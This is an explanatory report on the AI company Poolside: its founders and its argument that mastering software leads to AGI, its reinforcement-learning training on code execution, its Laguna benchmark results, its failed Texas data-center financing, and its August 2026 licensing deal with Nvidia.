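# Poolside: training AI on running code, paying for compute, and its public position on safety

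## The company and its argument that software leads to AGI

Poolside is an American AI company that trains its own models to write and maintain software. Jason Warner and Eiso Kant founded it in April 2023. Warner had been chief technology officer of the code-hosting platform GitHub, and Kant had run several startups for programmers. Their stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at human level or above. They argue that the fastest way to reach AGI is for AI to master software development first.

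Poolside builds foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. It bet in particular on reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries things and training adjusts it towards whatever earned a reward. At Poolside, the model writes code, a computer runs it, and the reward depends on the result. Its recent Laguna S is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters, run them and modify them.

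### From source{d} to Poolside

The idea is older than the company. In Latent Space's *Inside the Model Factory*, a podcast interview of July 2026, Kant traces it to a 2015 essay in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy showed that a simple neural network could learn to produce passable text and code one character at a time. After reading it, Kant switched his startup, source{d}, to working on language models for code. About 40 people worked on the problem until the end of 2019 and spent $12 million of investors' money. Kant calls the effort the biggest failure of his career, but he thinks the team was on the right track and should have kept making its models bigger.

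According to Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, Warner tried in 2017 to buy Kant's company, source{d}, and make it the AI at the core of GitHub. The deal fell through, but the two became friends. Warner later oversaw the launch of Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, and left for venture capital in 2021. After ChatGPT appeared, old acquaintances began texting Kant about his forgotten slide decks, and within months he and Warner had started a company.

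Most accounts name only those two as founders. TNW's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory*, a news report of August 2026, adds a third, Margarida Garcia. She had worked at source{d}, and Kant includes her when he describes the company before its incorporation. A speaker's biography from MIT Technology Review calls her "a founding team member and VP of Operations", so the accounts probably differ on whether to call her a founder, not on whether she was there.

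### American or French, and who runs it

Many reports have called Poolside French. In 2023 Sifted, a news site covering European startups, cited unnamed sources in reporting that the "US-based startup" had opened a French subsidiary and decided to move its headquarters to Paris. French investors, including the billionaire Xavier Niel and the state investment bank Bpifrance, had just put money into it. In September 2024, *AI startup Poolside nears $3 billion valuation before ever releasing product* (Berthelot and Ghosh, 2024) still described the company as "Paris-based".

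The company, however, told Sifted in 2024 that its headquarters remained in the United States and that it had built a team on both continents. When a Latent Space host said Poolside had started in France, Kant replied, "We from day zero were an American company." He attributes the European presence to Poolside's early decision not to recruit researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area, where he expected a bidding war for talent. The company instead worked remotely and opened offices in Paris, London and elsewhere.

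Nobody seriously disputes that Poolside was founded in the United States, though accounts of its beginnings differ. AI Engineer, a conference organizer, says it was founded in San Francisco, while The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, reports that Warner started work on it from Victoria, British Columbia. It is unclear whether the founders ever decided on a move to Paris, and the evidence that they did comes from anonymous sources. Poolside has a commercial reason to insist that it is American, since it sells to the American military. Still, "an American company with a large European staff" fits the record better than "French".

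The sources also differ on who is chief executive. Poolside's older pages list Warner as chief executive and Kant as chief technology officer, as did Konrad (2025) in *'Alien Intelligence'*, a June interview with the founders. By October, CoreWeave (2025), a cloud-computing firm announcing a partnership, was calling Kant "co-founder and co-CEO". Latent Space used the same title for Kant in July 2026, and The Logic used it for Warner a month later. But TNW calls Kant alone the chief executive, and in late November 2026 Poolside's website for government customers still referred to "our CEO Jason Warner". Warner and Kant have probably shared the job since some point in 2025, and the website is probably out of date.

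### What it sells, and to whom

As of May 2025, Poolside offered two models, according to Contrary Research. Malibu handled larger tasks through chat, and Point completed code as a programmer typed. Poolside tuned both on each customer's own code and documents. The public could not buy them. The customers were large companies and government agencies that Poolside would not identify. A month later, Konrad could get only a list of their sectors: defense, financial services, industrial manufacturing, software and the public sector. The founders gave no sales figures. Some customers complained to Contrary Research that Poolside's team was too small to support them properly after the sale.

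That complaint matters more for Poolside than it would for most AI companies, because Poolside installs its models on the customer's own machines. *Bring frontier AI to your mission*, Poolside's pitch to government, offers models that run on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection. Agencies receive the full weights and pay no fee per token (the unit of text a model processes). The suggested uses include rewriting decades-old defense code, analyzing sensor data offline and running AI in vehicles or at remote sites. Poolside names three partners, Vibrint, Sterling Computers and Hunted Labs, all of them suppliers to government, but no agency that uses its models. It offers businesses much the same arrangement, plus staff who work inside the customer's teams, whom *Outcomes, not tokens. Inside your boundary* calls "Forward Deployed Research Engineers".

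It is uncertain whether Poolside can continue this work. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to license Poolside's model-building software and offered jobs to 109 Poolside employees, who according to Latent Space were the overwhelming majority of the technical staff.

### The argument, step by step

Poolside has explained its reasoning twice, under almost the same title. Warner and Kant gave a short version in *Poolside's journey to AGI*, which Kant dates to April 2023. Wang, Zinov and colleagues, including both founders, gave a fuller version about two years later in *poolside's journey to AGI*.

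Warner and Kant argue that to build a large piece of software, a developer has to reason, plan over many steps, weigh alternatives and hold a working model of the part of the world the software deals with. Those abilities make up much of human intelligence, and by this argument a model that could do the job would need them too. The claim that programming requires these abilities is plausible for people but a conjecture for machines, since a model might find some other way to produce working software. Warner and Kant describe several of their technical views as "strong beliefs, weakly held", to be settled by results.

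The case for training AI on code is stronger. Every experiment runs on a computer, without a robot or laboratory, and the computer can check the result automatically by compiling the program and running its tests. Researchers call a reward computed this way, without human judgment, a verifiable reward. Few other fields offer one so easily across such a variety of tasks, and there is no equivalent automatic check for a legal brief, for example.

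Language models learn mostly from the web, and Wang and colleagues see two problems with that. The supply of difficult, high-quality text is finite, and the web mostly preserves finished products, such as published code or physics textbooks, without the thinking that led to them. They argue that RL could help with both problems. A model that practises on software tasks generates new experience, which they compare to renewable energy, with the web as fossil fuel. RL could also push a model to work out the reasoning behind existing text. They say almost nothing about how this second part would work, and invite readers to join the team to find out.

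Kant has since qualified this view. He told Latent Space that RL runs draw on a limited stock of tasks, numbering in the millions, which restricts how much computing power a developer can usefully apply at once. Experience is therefore not quite the "never-ending pool" described on the vision page, because someone or something has to build each task and a way to check the result. Kant also said he was unsure that more training environments alone would lead to AGI, and that developers were still getting far too little out of the web.

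The last step of the argument is that skill in software transfers to other domains. Warner and Kant write that mastery of software "generalizes to being able to think and reason and plan", and that these general abilities then make everything else possible. Wang and colleagues hope the transfer will also reach vision and physical action, arguing that a system that already understands the world through language needs much less data to learn them.

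The founders therefore planned three stages. Poolside would first build the most capable AI for software work, to assist developers. Then it would let anyone build software, with the AI leading and the human assisting. Finally, it would generalize those capabilities to all other fields. The order is partly commercial, because the early stages were meant to keep the company in business until it reached the last one.

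Kant also predicted in early 2025 that AI would reach human level in knowledge work within 18 to 36 months, or between the second half of 2026 and early 2028. The forecast is still open. In July 2026 he said that AI agents were writing code, launching experiments and evaluating results at Poolside, but that people still supplied the ideas and helped with the debugging. A month later the founders told investors that AI models were earning their revenue from coding "and soon from all of knowledge work", implying that most knowledge work was still to come.

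### Does skill in code carry over?

The plan's whole third stage depends on transfer, and Poolside's own evidence for it is thin. Kant says Laguna S is good at deep research (long investigations across many documents), although nobody trained it for that. He adds that it did really well in first runs on LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning, but that Poolside would not publish the result because it had not had time to check it properly. Poolside deserves credit for holding the result back, but outsiders have only one founder's impression to go on.

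Academic researchers have tested the question more directly, and their results support a weaker claim than Poolside's. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) used 92,000 problems with checkable answers in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and table reading to test whether RL in one field helped in others. Models improved readily at mathematics, code and science when trained on other fields, but improved meaningfully at logic, simulation and table reading only when trained on those fields themselves. The paper's explanation is that models already see a great deal of mathematics, code and science in their original training text, so RL in almost any field can draw out those abilities. If so, practice on code would help most in fields a model already knows well.

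*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested in two ways whether gains from RL carry over to other fields. It compared a range of open-weight models before and after RL, and it also trained models with RL on single fields and tested them across many. In both cases, RL led to substantial gains on tasks similar to the training tasks. Gains on other tasks were inconsistent and could disappear when the new field required a different pattern of reasoning.

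Neither study settles the question for Poolside, because academics mostly use short, self-contained code problems, while Poolside is betting on long projects in real codebases, which might teach something broader. Kant suggests what that might be by quoting Pengming Wang, one of his heads of applied research, who attributes much of Laguna S's improvement to "different behavior" more than to added intelligence: the model checks its work, backtracks and does not claim success too early. These habits could well be useful to an accountant's assistant, but they are much less than the model of the world expected under the 2023 argument.

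Habits learned from code do not give a model factual knowledge. Kant accepts that Poolside has not tried to put the best medical or legal knowledge into its models, and expects to add such data later or let the model look it up. Focusing on code may also weaken factual recall, at least in small models. Latent Space's news digest for August 2026 relays reports from users of Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight Chinese model, who found it better than its predecessor at coding and using tools but worse at recalling obscure facts. The reports are informal, but they are consistent with the model's lower score on a benchmark of factual knowledge.

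Another objection is that general-purpose models have advanced from simple code assistance to the work of a junior developer. According to Contrary Research, Poolside began with the conviction that they could not. Kant told Latent Space that the best models in the world were Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, both general-purpose, and that Poolside's staff use other companies' models alongside their own. Poolside's *Introducing Laguna S 2.1* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a general model more than twenty times larger than Laguna S 2.1, scored 88.3 on a test of command-line work, compared with 70.2 for Laguna.

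Poolside's standing reply to the charge of narrowness is that it is "not software only", because it will move from code to other fields once its models are good enough. This answers the charge, but it does not show that starting with software is faster, as Poolside originally claimed. The leading companies did not have to choose between software and other fields. Their success does support Poolside's underlying idea about training. Poolside was early to RL on code, which Kant himself says is now common practice. But every large laboratory has now adopted it, so specializing in it gives a small company like Poolside no advantage.

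In their August 2026 letter to investors, excerpts of which Latent Space published, the founders divide valuable problems into those that more intelligence can solve, such as building software, accounting or proving a theorem, and those that also need real-world experiments, such as curing cancer. They expect the first kind to become "a low margin commodity" and the second to hold the lasting value. This view differs sharply from the claim that skill at software generalizes to all other fields, because practice on code cannot replace those experiments. They wrote that they were "not ready to share the updated vision" that replaces the three-stage plan.

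## How Poolside trains models by running their code

Poolside trains its models using reinforcement learning with rewards based on running the model's code, an approach it calls Reinforcement Learning from Code Execution Feedback (RLCEF). Most of the public detail comes from Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, which appeared in May 2026, a month after the two models it describes.

RL is the last stage of training. Both models first learned to predict text and code from more than 30 trillion tokens. They then imitated about 60 billion tokens of worked examples in chat, reasoning and programming. After that, they imitated another 40 billion tokens, mostly records of AI agents working on code, in up to three passes. An open-source model from outside Poolside produced some of those records. The imitation stages matter because RL can only reinforce successes that occur, so it can't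 teach a model to fix bugs if the model never fixes one.

### Turning old bug fixes into tasks

Many of the tasks come from commits, which are recorded changes to a codebase. For example, if a programmer fixed a bug in a public project and added tests for the fix, Poolside gives the model the unfixed project and a description of the problem. It keeps the new tests hidden and uses the programmer's change as a reference solution.

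Poolside then checks that the tests pass with the programmer's change and fail without it. If they passed either way, the model would earn a reward for doing nothing. Poolside also filters the projects by popularity and code quality. This process yielded between 30,000 and 60,000 tasks from about 236,000 commits.

Each task also needs a runnable copy of the project. Poolside packages the code and everything it depends on in a container, an isolated environment that a computer can start and discard as needed. Many projects do not build without extra work, and Poolside increasingly has AI agents write the build instructions that its engineers used to write.

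Poolside's claims about the scale of this training have grown. Contrary Research put the number of open-source repositories at more than 500,000. In October 2025 TBPN Digest (2025), a site that summarizes a technology talk show, relayed a claim that one million codebases supported "hundreds of billions of agent tasks". Poolside's technical report also gives roughly one million repositories. The task figure presumably counts everything someone could ask an agent to do in those codebases. The tens of thousands of commit tasks that passed the checks are a better guide to what is ready for training, though Poolside also uses public datasets, command-line tasks and mathematics problems that the model must solve by running code.

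### One turn of the loop

Poolside's April 2026 release post, *Laguna XS.2 and M.1*, describes the training loop. The training program sends out the latest version of the model. Other programs pick tasks, start a container for each one and run the model inside Poolside's harness, the software that gives a model tools, files and a terminal so it can act as an agent. Customers use the same harness. The model reads files, edits code and runs commands until it finishes or reaches a limit. The system then scores the trajectory, the full record of the agent's steps, and the training program uses it to produce the next version. Several thousand containers run at any moment.

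An attempt scores 1 if the code passes the hidden tests and 0 if it fails them or runs out of time. It scores −0.1 if it ends in a garbled command or if the agent gives up after too few steps.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts to fix a bug, and two pass. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the mean reward is 0.25. A basic version of the method subtracts this mean from each attempt's reward, so the passing attempts get +0.75 and the failing ones get −0.25. Training then makes the choices in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from them.

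Poolside makes two changes to this calculation. It compares each attempt only with the others in its group, and it gives longer attempts more weight in the comparison. Let $R_k$ be the reward for attempt $k$ and $n_k$ the number of tokens the model wrote in it. The advantage of attempt $i$ is then its own reward minus the average reward of the other attempts, weighted by length:

$$\text{advantage}_i = R_i - \frac{\sum_{k \neq i} n_k R_k}{\sum_{k \neq i} n_k}$$

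When all eight attempts are equally long, a passing attempt is compared with seven others, one of which passed, so its advantage is 1 − 1/7, or about +0.86. A failing attempt is compared with seven others, two of which passed, so its advantage is about −0.29. These are the basic figures multiplied by 8/7, so leaving out the attempt itself changes little. Differences in length can have a larger effect. If one of the two passing attempts is four times as long as each of the others, the failing attempts get −0.50 instead of −0.29, and the shorter passing attempt gets +0.60 instead of +0.86.

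Poolside applies the advantage to every token the model wrote in the attempt, without trying to work out which steps fixed the bug. Over enough tries, useful steps should appear more often in attempts that pass. Poolside does single out steps in which a tool call caused an error, and gives them a penalty of −0.05.

Poolside drops tasks that the model always or never solved before RL began, because a group of attempts with identical scores provides no training signal. It samples the harder remaining tasks more often, so a task with a 25% pass rate comes up three times as often as one with a 75% pass rate.

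### Why more chips do not speed it up much

An agent can spend a long time reading files and rerunning tests. If training waited for every attempt in a batch to finish, expensive chips would sit idle, so Poolside runs training and attempts at the same time. The drawback is that the current model may be learning from an older version's attempts.

To train on attempts made by an older version of the model, Poolside uses a variant of CISPO, an algorithm from the Chinese developer MiniMax. For each token, CISPO divides the probability the current model assigns by the probability the older model assigned. If the probability has risen from 2% to 6%, the token counts three times as much. Poolside caps this ratio at five so that a few tokens from outdated attempts cannot dominate an update. It chose the method after comparing it with two other common algorithms, and reports that runs stayed stable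 for many days.

Even when attempts run in parallel, the stock of tasks sets the limit that Kant described to Latent Space. If a developer has 50,000 tasks and uses 500 for each update, the model gets 100 updates from one pass through the stock. With ten times as many chips, the developer could use 5,000 tasks per update, but the model would get only ten updates, and each would have to wait for slow agents to finish. The number of tasks therefore limits how many can usefully go into each update, and beyond that point extra chips do little to shorten RL. This helps explain why Poolside puts so much effort into making new tasks automatically.

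### Evidence from outside the company

The main text of Poolside's technical report does not compare the models' coding scores before and after RL, so it is hard to tell how much of their ability comes from RLCEF rather than earlier training stages. Better evidence for the general idea of training models by running their code comes from *RLEF*, which Gehring and colleagues at Meta presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025.

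Gehring and colleagues had models write programs for competition problems and ran each program on a public set of tests. If a program failed, the model received the results and could try again, up to a fixed number of turns. A separate, private set of tests then determined the reward, much as hidden tests do at Poolside.

Before this training, even strong models gained less from using the feedback than from starting over several times. After it, models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters both improved by a large margin and outperformed earlier methods with fewer samples. The result supports the principle behind RLCEF, that models can learn to use the results of running their code. It does not show how large the gains would be on Poolside's tasks, which are usually much longer than competition problems.

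### The Model Factory

Poolside has emphasized the process of building models as much as the models themselves. Its Model Factory, which Nvidia later agreed to license, is the internal software it uses to prepare data and to train, test and release models. Kant told Latent Space that the software is meant to shorten the time from a researcher's idea to a trustworthy result, and from there to the next model.

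Poolside decided early on to stream data into training. Its Blender service mixes data from several sources as training runs, so training can start before all the data is ready. A researcher can ask for 20% from one source and 10% from another by editing a settings file. Developers commonly prepare a whole dataset and copy it to the machines before training, so a correction can force them to repeat much of the work.

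Poolside also keeps every version of its code and data. Researchers can trace a finished model back to the run that produced it, and a piece of training text back to the document it came from. Kant says he could still reproduce runs from two years ago. He admits Poolside took about a year and a half to become this rigorous, and that many of its early experiments were "YOLO runs".

Poolside trained Laguna M.1 on 6,144 Nvidia H200 chips. Rowell and Kant, in *Titan, the Model Factory's furnace*, put the full cluster at about 10,000. Large clusters fail in odd ways, so the training system regularly compares copies of the model that should be identical. During one run, Poolside traced wildly abnormal readings to a single machine that had been making arithmetic errors without reporting them. The same machine had been used in earlier runs, where it caused only subtle symptoms.

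According to Kant, fewer than 70 researchers and 35 engineers run between 10,000 and 20,000 experiments a month. That is well over 100 per researcher, but one idea can account for many of them. Air Street Press, a venture firm's newsletter, reports that one researcher used a simple loop to test 500 variations on a model's architecture over a weekend.

AutoMixer is the tool that chooses the blend of training data. It trains about 60 small models on different blends, predicts from their scores how other blends would perform, and searches for the best one. In a trial on a larger model, the blend it chose raised scores on one coding benchmark by 43% and on a test of school mathematics by 41%, compared with a blend that people had designed. Scores on four tests of commonsense reasoning fell by between 0.9% and 6.8%. These losses are modest, but they suggest that optimizing for code and mathematics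 weakens performance on other tasks.

AI agents now do part of this work, including running experiments and monitoring training. Kant says they contribute most on the data side and are starting to contribute to model architecture, which he sees as the first signs of AI improving AI. His account is a useful description but not a measurement, since it rests partly on what he sees on researchers' screens as he walks past.

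The release dates are firmer evidence of the factory's value. Poolside finished the first stage of M.1's training at the end of 2025 and released the model about four months later. Laguna XS.2 took five weeks from the start of training to release, and the larger Laguna S 2.1 took under nine. Part of the speedup comes from reusing M.1's data and methods, but the factory is designed to make that reuse possible.

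### From Malibu to Laguna

Poolside's first products, Malibu and Point, date from 2024. According to *Foundational AI models for autonomous code generation*, European Stack's web profile of the company, Malibu has a context window of more than one million tokens and Point completes code in under 200 milliseconds. At that time, coding models mainly answered questions and completed lines. Poolside built its later Laguna models to work as agents over many steps.

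All the Laguna models are mixtures of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token. M.1, for example, has 225.8 billion parameters but uses 23.4 billion at a time, so it takes less compute to run than its size suggests. The table shows Poolside's own scores on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The benchmark changed between versions 2.0 and 2.1, so scores on the two are not directly comparable.

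| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active per token | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laguna M.1 | April 2026 | 225.8B | 23.4B | 45.8 (version 2.0) |
| Laguna XS.2 | April 2026 | 33.4B | 3B | 35.7 (version 2.0) |
| Laguna XS 2.1 | by July 2026 | 33B | 3B | 33.4 (version 2.1) |
| Laguna S 2.1 | July 2026 | 118B | 8B | 70.2 (version 2.1) |

Poolside described M.1 and XS.2 as competitive with the best open models of their size, which slightly overstated their results. XS.2 scored 69.9 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software issues, against 73.4 for Alibaba's Qwen3.6, a general-purpose model of almost the same size. Qwen3.6 also led on the other three benchmarks that Poolside reported. M.1 beat Mistral's coding model Devstral 2 on every benchmark where both had scores, but it trailed DeepSeek-V4-Flash on all four.

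Small differences in such scores deserve little weight. Between April and May, Poolside lengthened the models' context and changed some test settings. Over the same period, XS.2's Terminal-Bench score rose from 30.1 to 35.7 and its score on a multilingual coding test fell from 62.4 to 57.7.

S 2.1, released on July 21, 2026, was a much bigger step. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks on which partial progress is difficult, it scored 40.4, while XS 2.1 managed 0.3. Poolside compared it with the leading models of the time:

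| Benchmark | Laguna S 2.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 70.2 | 88.8 | 88.0 | 88.3 | 64.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 59.4 | – | 80.3 | – | 55.4 |
| DeepSWE | 40.4 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 69.0 | 9.0 |

Poolside ran its own model in its own harness. For each rival model, it used the highest score it could find from the developer, the benchmark's creators or a third party, which if anything favors the rivals. It also published the trajectories behind its own scores. According to Air Street Press' *Poolside’s Laguna S 2.1*, every model ahead of S 2.1 was either closed or at least 2.5 times larger.

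### Did Poolside reach its first goal?

The founders planned first to build the most capable AI for software work, but by July 2026 Poolside had not done so. S 2.1 ranked eleventh of 22 models on Poolside's Terminal-Bench list and thirteenth of 19 on its DeepSWE list, and general-purpose models held the top places on both. The DeepSWE gap of more than 30 points is far too large for test settings to explain.

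The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that concentrating on code produces a better coding model for a given size. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super and Mistral Small 4 are almost the same size as S 2.1, but they scored 38.6 and 21.4 on Terminal-Bench, while S 2.1 scored 70.2. The advantage disappears among the smaller models, where Qwen3.6 scored 44.9 and XS 2.1 only 33.4. Specialization therefore cannot fully explain S 2.1's results, and differences in data, training methods and release dates probably matter too.

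Kant told Latent Space that as soon as Poolside no longer needed the chips for S 2.1, it moved them to a new and much larger Laguna M.

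## Funding, the Texas data center and the Nvidia deal

Poolside had hoped to have far more chips by then. In October 2025 it had announced a deal for more than 40,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300s, about four times as many chips as it had, and a plan to build an enormous data center in Texas. Both plans depended on money it had not yet raised.

### From seed money to a $3 billion valuation

Poolside raised $26 million in seed funding and another $100 million soon afterward, according to Wikiwand's *Poolside AI*, a copy of the company's Wikipedia entry. Clark gives the same $126 million total in *AI Startup Poolside Wants a $2 Billion Valuation*. She reported in 2024 that the company was seeking a $2 billion valuation, roughly four times its previous one, which implies that the earlier valuation was about $500 million.

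In October 2024, Poolside raised $500 million in a Series B round led by Bain Capital Ventures, at a valuation of about $3 billion. Sacra's *Poolside*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, lists Nvidia, eBay Ventures, DST Global and Citi Ventures among the other investors. The money was for developing AI that automates coding, with government and defense as the main market. At the time, Poolside had not released a model to the public.

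| Date | Amount | Valuation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 2024 | $126 million | about $500 million (implied) | Raised |
| October 2024 | $500 million | about $3 billion | Raised |
| October 2025 | $2 billion | $12 billion | Not completed |
| August 2026 | $1 billion, from Nvidia | $12 billion before the investment | Agreed |

### The plan of October 2025

Warner and Kant announced Project Horizon on October 15, 2025, in a post that the American Public Power Association quotes. They planned a 2-gigawatt campus on 568 acres in West Texas, to be built in eight phases of 250 megawatts. Two gigawatts is about the capacity of the Hoover Dam, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *Startup to Build Self-Powered Data Center Complex in Permian Basin*. The site is on the Mitchell family's Longfellow Ranch, in a region with abundant natural gas, which turbines on the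 campus would burn to generate electricity.

The cloud-computing company CoreWeave would supply Poolside with the GB300 cluster, starting in December 2025. It would also rent the first 250 megawatts of Horizon for 15 years, with another 500 megawatts reserved for expansion. Horizon's first phase was not due until late 2026, according to The Real Deal's *Nvidia-backed firms plan massive West Texas AI data center* (2025), so the cluster's start date could not have depended on it.

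The founders wrote that the agreement "secures both our immediate and long-term compute needs", but the funding was much less certain. Dataconomy, citing a Bloomberg report, said Poolside planned to raise $2 billion and had commitments for just over $1 billion, including about $700 million from existing investors. Nvidia would invest $500 million, or up to $1 billion if Poolside raised the rest. TNW later wrote that Nvidia had "committed up to $1bn" without mentioning that condition.

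The Real Deal gives the valuation as $14 billion instead of $12 billion, probably because its figure includes the $2 billion of new money.

### Why a model developer would build its own power supply

Poolside reasoned that a company training the largest models needs electricity and buildings as much as chips, and that others control the supply of both. In a post quoted in Data Center Frontier's *How CoreWeave and Poolside Are Teaming Up in West Texas* (2025), the company wrote, "If you don't control your infrastructure, you don't control your destiny". Kant wanted Poolside to be integrated "from dirt to intelligence".

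Horizon would generate its own power on site ("behind the meter") and use the grid mainly as a backup. A large data center can wait years for a grid connection, and Texas regulators can now cut power to big users during shortages. Nearby gas would also be cheap. In principle, Poolside could then expand without bidding against richer companies for data centers owned by others.

The modular design addressed a different delay, the years an owner may wait before any part of a new data center is usable. Builders usually construct a data center in sequence, with thousands of workers on site. Poolside planned to have factories build 2-megawatt data halls, complete with power and cooling equipment, while crews prepared the land. Each hall would be usable once crews had placed and connected it, so Poolside could train on the first few while the rest of a 250-megawatt phase was still arriving. Starting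 early matters because chips lose value quickly as newer ones appear. The smaller on-site crew would also be easier to house in a remote part of Texas.

The engineering case for the design was reasonable, but the design did little to reduce the cost. A 2-gigawatt data center would normally cost about $16 billion without the chips, according to The Real Deal, or roughly 25 times everything Poolside had raised. Modular construction might lower that somewhat. But a developer borrowing on that scale needs a tenant whose rent can repay the lenders, so the CoreWeave lease was essential to the project.

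### How the plan came apart

In their August 2026 letter to investors, the founders wrote that they'd had six weeks at the end of 2025 to raise $2 billion for the cluster, or about $50,000 per chip. They did not close the round in time and lost the chips, which were due to come online in January.

The fullest outside account is the Financial Times' *Poolside hunts data centre partners after CoreWeave deal falls through*, from April 2026. Five people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Poolside could not bring the first cluster online by CoreWeave's deadline, and that the two companies then ended their contract. This probably describes the same failure from another side, since CoreWeave was supplying the chips and Poolside had to find the money. CoreWeave said only that the companies had chosen different paths for "their own strategic and timing reasons". *Poolside Pursues New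 Partners for Texas Data Center Following CoreWeave Deal Breakdown* (Young, 2026) relies on the newspaper's report, so it is not independent confirmation.

The two accounts differ more on why Poolside never got the money. The founders emphasize the short deadline, while the Financial Times' sources say investors doubted Poolside could train models as sophisticated as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The deadline can't be the whole explanation, because the round was still stalled in April, months after the six-week deadline had passed. Losing the cluster must also have made Poolside harder to fund.

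Poolside needed a strong model to convince investors, but it wanted their money to train one. It hoped a release in April would revive the talks. That month, Poolside released Laguna M.1 and XS.2, both trained on the chips it already had.

The founders also told investors that 10,000 to 20,000 GB300s would have been enough to build a model that rivaled the best. Nobody can test that claim now, though Laguna S 2.1's scores for its size offer a little support.

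### Horizon without CoreWeave

In January 2026 Poolside moved the data center project into a separate business, Poolside Infrastructure Company. The split was meant to appeal to different investors, according to the Financial Times, since people who finance power plants and buildings may not want to invest in AI models. In February the new company obtained a $63 million bridge loan to buy equipment, according to Cahill (2026), the law firm that represented the loan's arrangers. The loan is substantial for a project at this stage, but it is less than half a percent of $16 billion.

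Poolside also looked for a new tenant. It talked to Google and other cloud providers, hoping for commitments that would support 400 megawatts of construction. By April the talks with Google were no longer active, according to one person familiar with Google's position. Another person, familiar with Poolside's strategy, said the company was confident that Google or a "stronger and better partner" would step in.

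By June, some work had begun at the site. Hoodline's *Remote West Texas AI Fortress Swears It Won’t Drain Fort Stockton Dry* (2026), an article written with AI assistance, reports that satellite images from March showed that crews had graded the land. But Global Energy Monitor's *Project Horizon power station*, an entry in a public database of power plants, still listed the first 250-megawatt unit as pre-construction, which made the original target of late 2026 very unlikely.

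Local activists and some county officials were skeptical, mainly because of past disputes in Texas over water and the grid. Poolside Infrastructure Company says it will cool the chips with a closed loop of groundwater that is unfit for drinking. Its chief executive, Robert Bonar, told Forbes that toilets would use more water than cooling. If the design works as described, the objection about water is weak. The turbines' emissions are a more serious concern, which the company plans to address with carbon-capture equipment.

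The project also seems to have shrunk. In an August 17 press release announcing a new chief financial officer, Poolside Infrastructure Company (2026) described Horizon as "a 400 MW data center", a fifth of the original plan. A few days later, TNW gave the size as 1.2 gigawatts. The company's figure is the better guide to its current plan, and it matches the capacity discussed with Google.

Conditions have since become harder for data center developers. The Star's *Data centre backlash slows new cloud venture* (2026) reported in September that Texas had turned against data centers, disrupting some of another cloud company's plans. It also reported that builders were waiting almost a year for transformers. Google had also taken over a Wyoming project after losing confidence in the developer, Crusoe. Large customers still want capacity, but they may be reluctant to trust a developer that has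 already missed a deadline.

### The Nvidia deal

On August 20, 2026, the newsletter Newcomer published details of the founders' letter to investors about an agreement with Nvidia. Nvidia would pay $6 billion to license the Model Factory, Poolside's software for building models, and offer jobs to 109 Poolside employees. It would also invest $1 billion for about 8% of Poolside, valuing the company at $12 billion before the investment. Warner, Kant and Garcia would stay at Poolside.

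Nvidia was therefore offering $7 billion in all, less than a year after Poolside had failed to raise $2 billion. The investment was at the same valuation as the failed round, and the amount was the most Nvidia had considered putting into that round.

Poolside intends to distribute the $6 billion license fee to its investors by the end of 2027. That is more than nine times the $626 million it had raised. If the Series B investors bought a sixth of the company for their $500 million and still own that share, a proportional payout would give them about $1 billion, and they would keep their stock. It is unclear whether the $12 billion valuation includes the cash Poolside plans to pay out. If it does, Nvidia valued the rest of the business at about $6 billion.

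The founders attributed the decision mainly to the cost of keeping up. They expect the best models of 2027 to need a cluster "far more than an order of magnitude" larger than the 10,000 to 20,000 chips they say would have sufficed before. That means well over 100,000 chips, or more than $5 billion at the price of the lost cluster. They added that data center space and computing contracts were also scarce. Horizon was supposed to solve that shortage for Poolside, but it was far from ready.

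Nvidia's reasons are less clear. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Kwon (2026) reports in *엔비디아, 첨단 오픈소스 AI 개발사 우회 인수* that about 100 Poolside engineers will work on Nemotron, Nvidia's own open-weight models. Kwon presents the deal as a response to China's growing influence in open models. Laguna S 2.1 had far outscored Nemotron 3 Super, so Nvidia had good reason to want the people who built Laguna, but that does not explain the price. Amir Efrati, a reporter at The Information, wrote that it was not clear why Nvidia was paying such a large fee for the license.

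### A license or a takeover?

The founders told investors that the deal was "not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire" (buying a company mainly to get its staff). The first claim is accurate, because Nvidia will own only a minority of Poolside and the license is non-exclusive, so Poolside can sell the same software to Nvidia's competitors.

The Nvidia deal looks much like an acquihire. Kant said in July that fewer than 115 engineers and researchers worked on Laguna S 2.1. Nvidia made offers to 109 people who, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Pays $6 Billion to License Poolside AI Model-Development Software*, were involved in making the Laguna models. If all of them belonged to the group Kant described, Nvidia tried to hire at least 95% of it. The main difference from an ordinary acquihire is that the founders are not joining Nvidia.

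Nvidia has made similar deals before. In September 2025 it spent more than $900 million to license technology from Enfabrica, a maker of networking chips, and to hire its chief executive and other staff. In December it agreed to pay $20 billion to license technology from Groq, which designs chips for running AI models, and hired its founder, its president and other employees. "We haven't acquired Groq", an Nvidia spokesperson told PYMNTS at the time. Groq continued to operate, and in August 2026 investors valued it at $3.5 billion.

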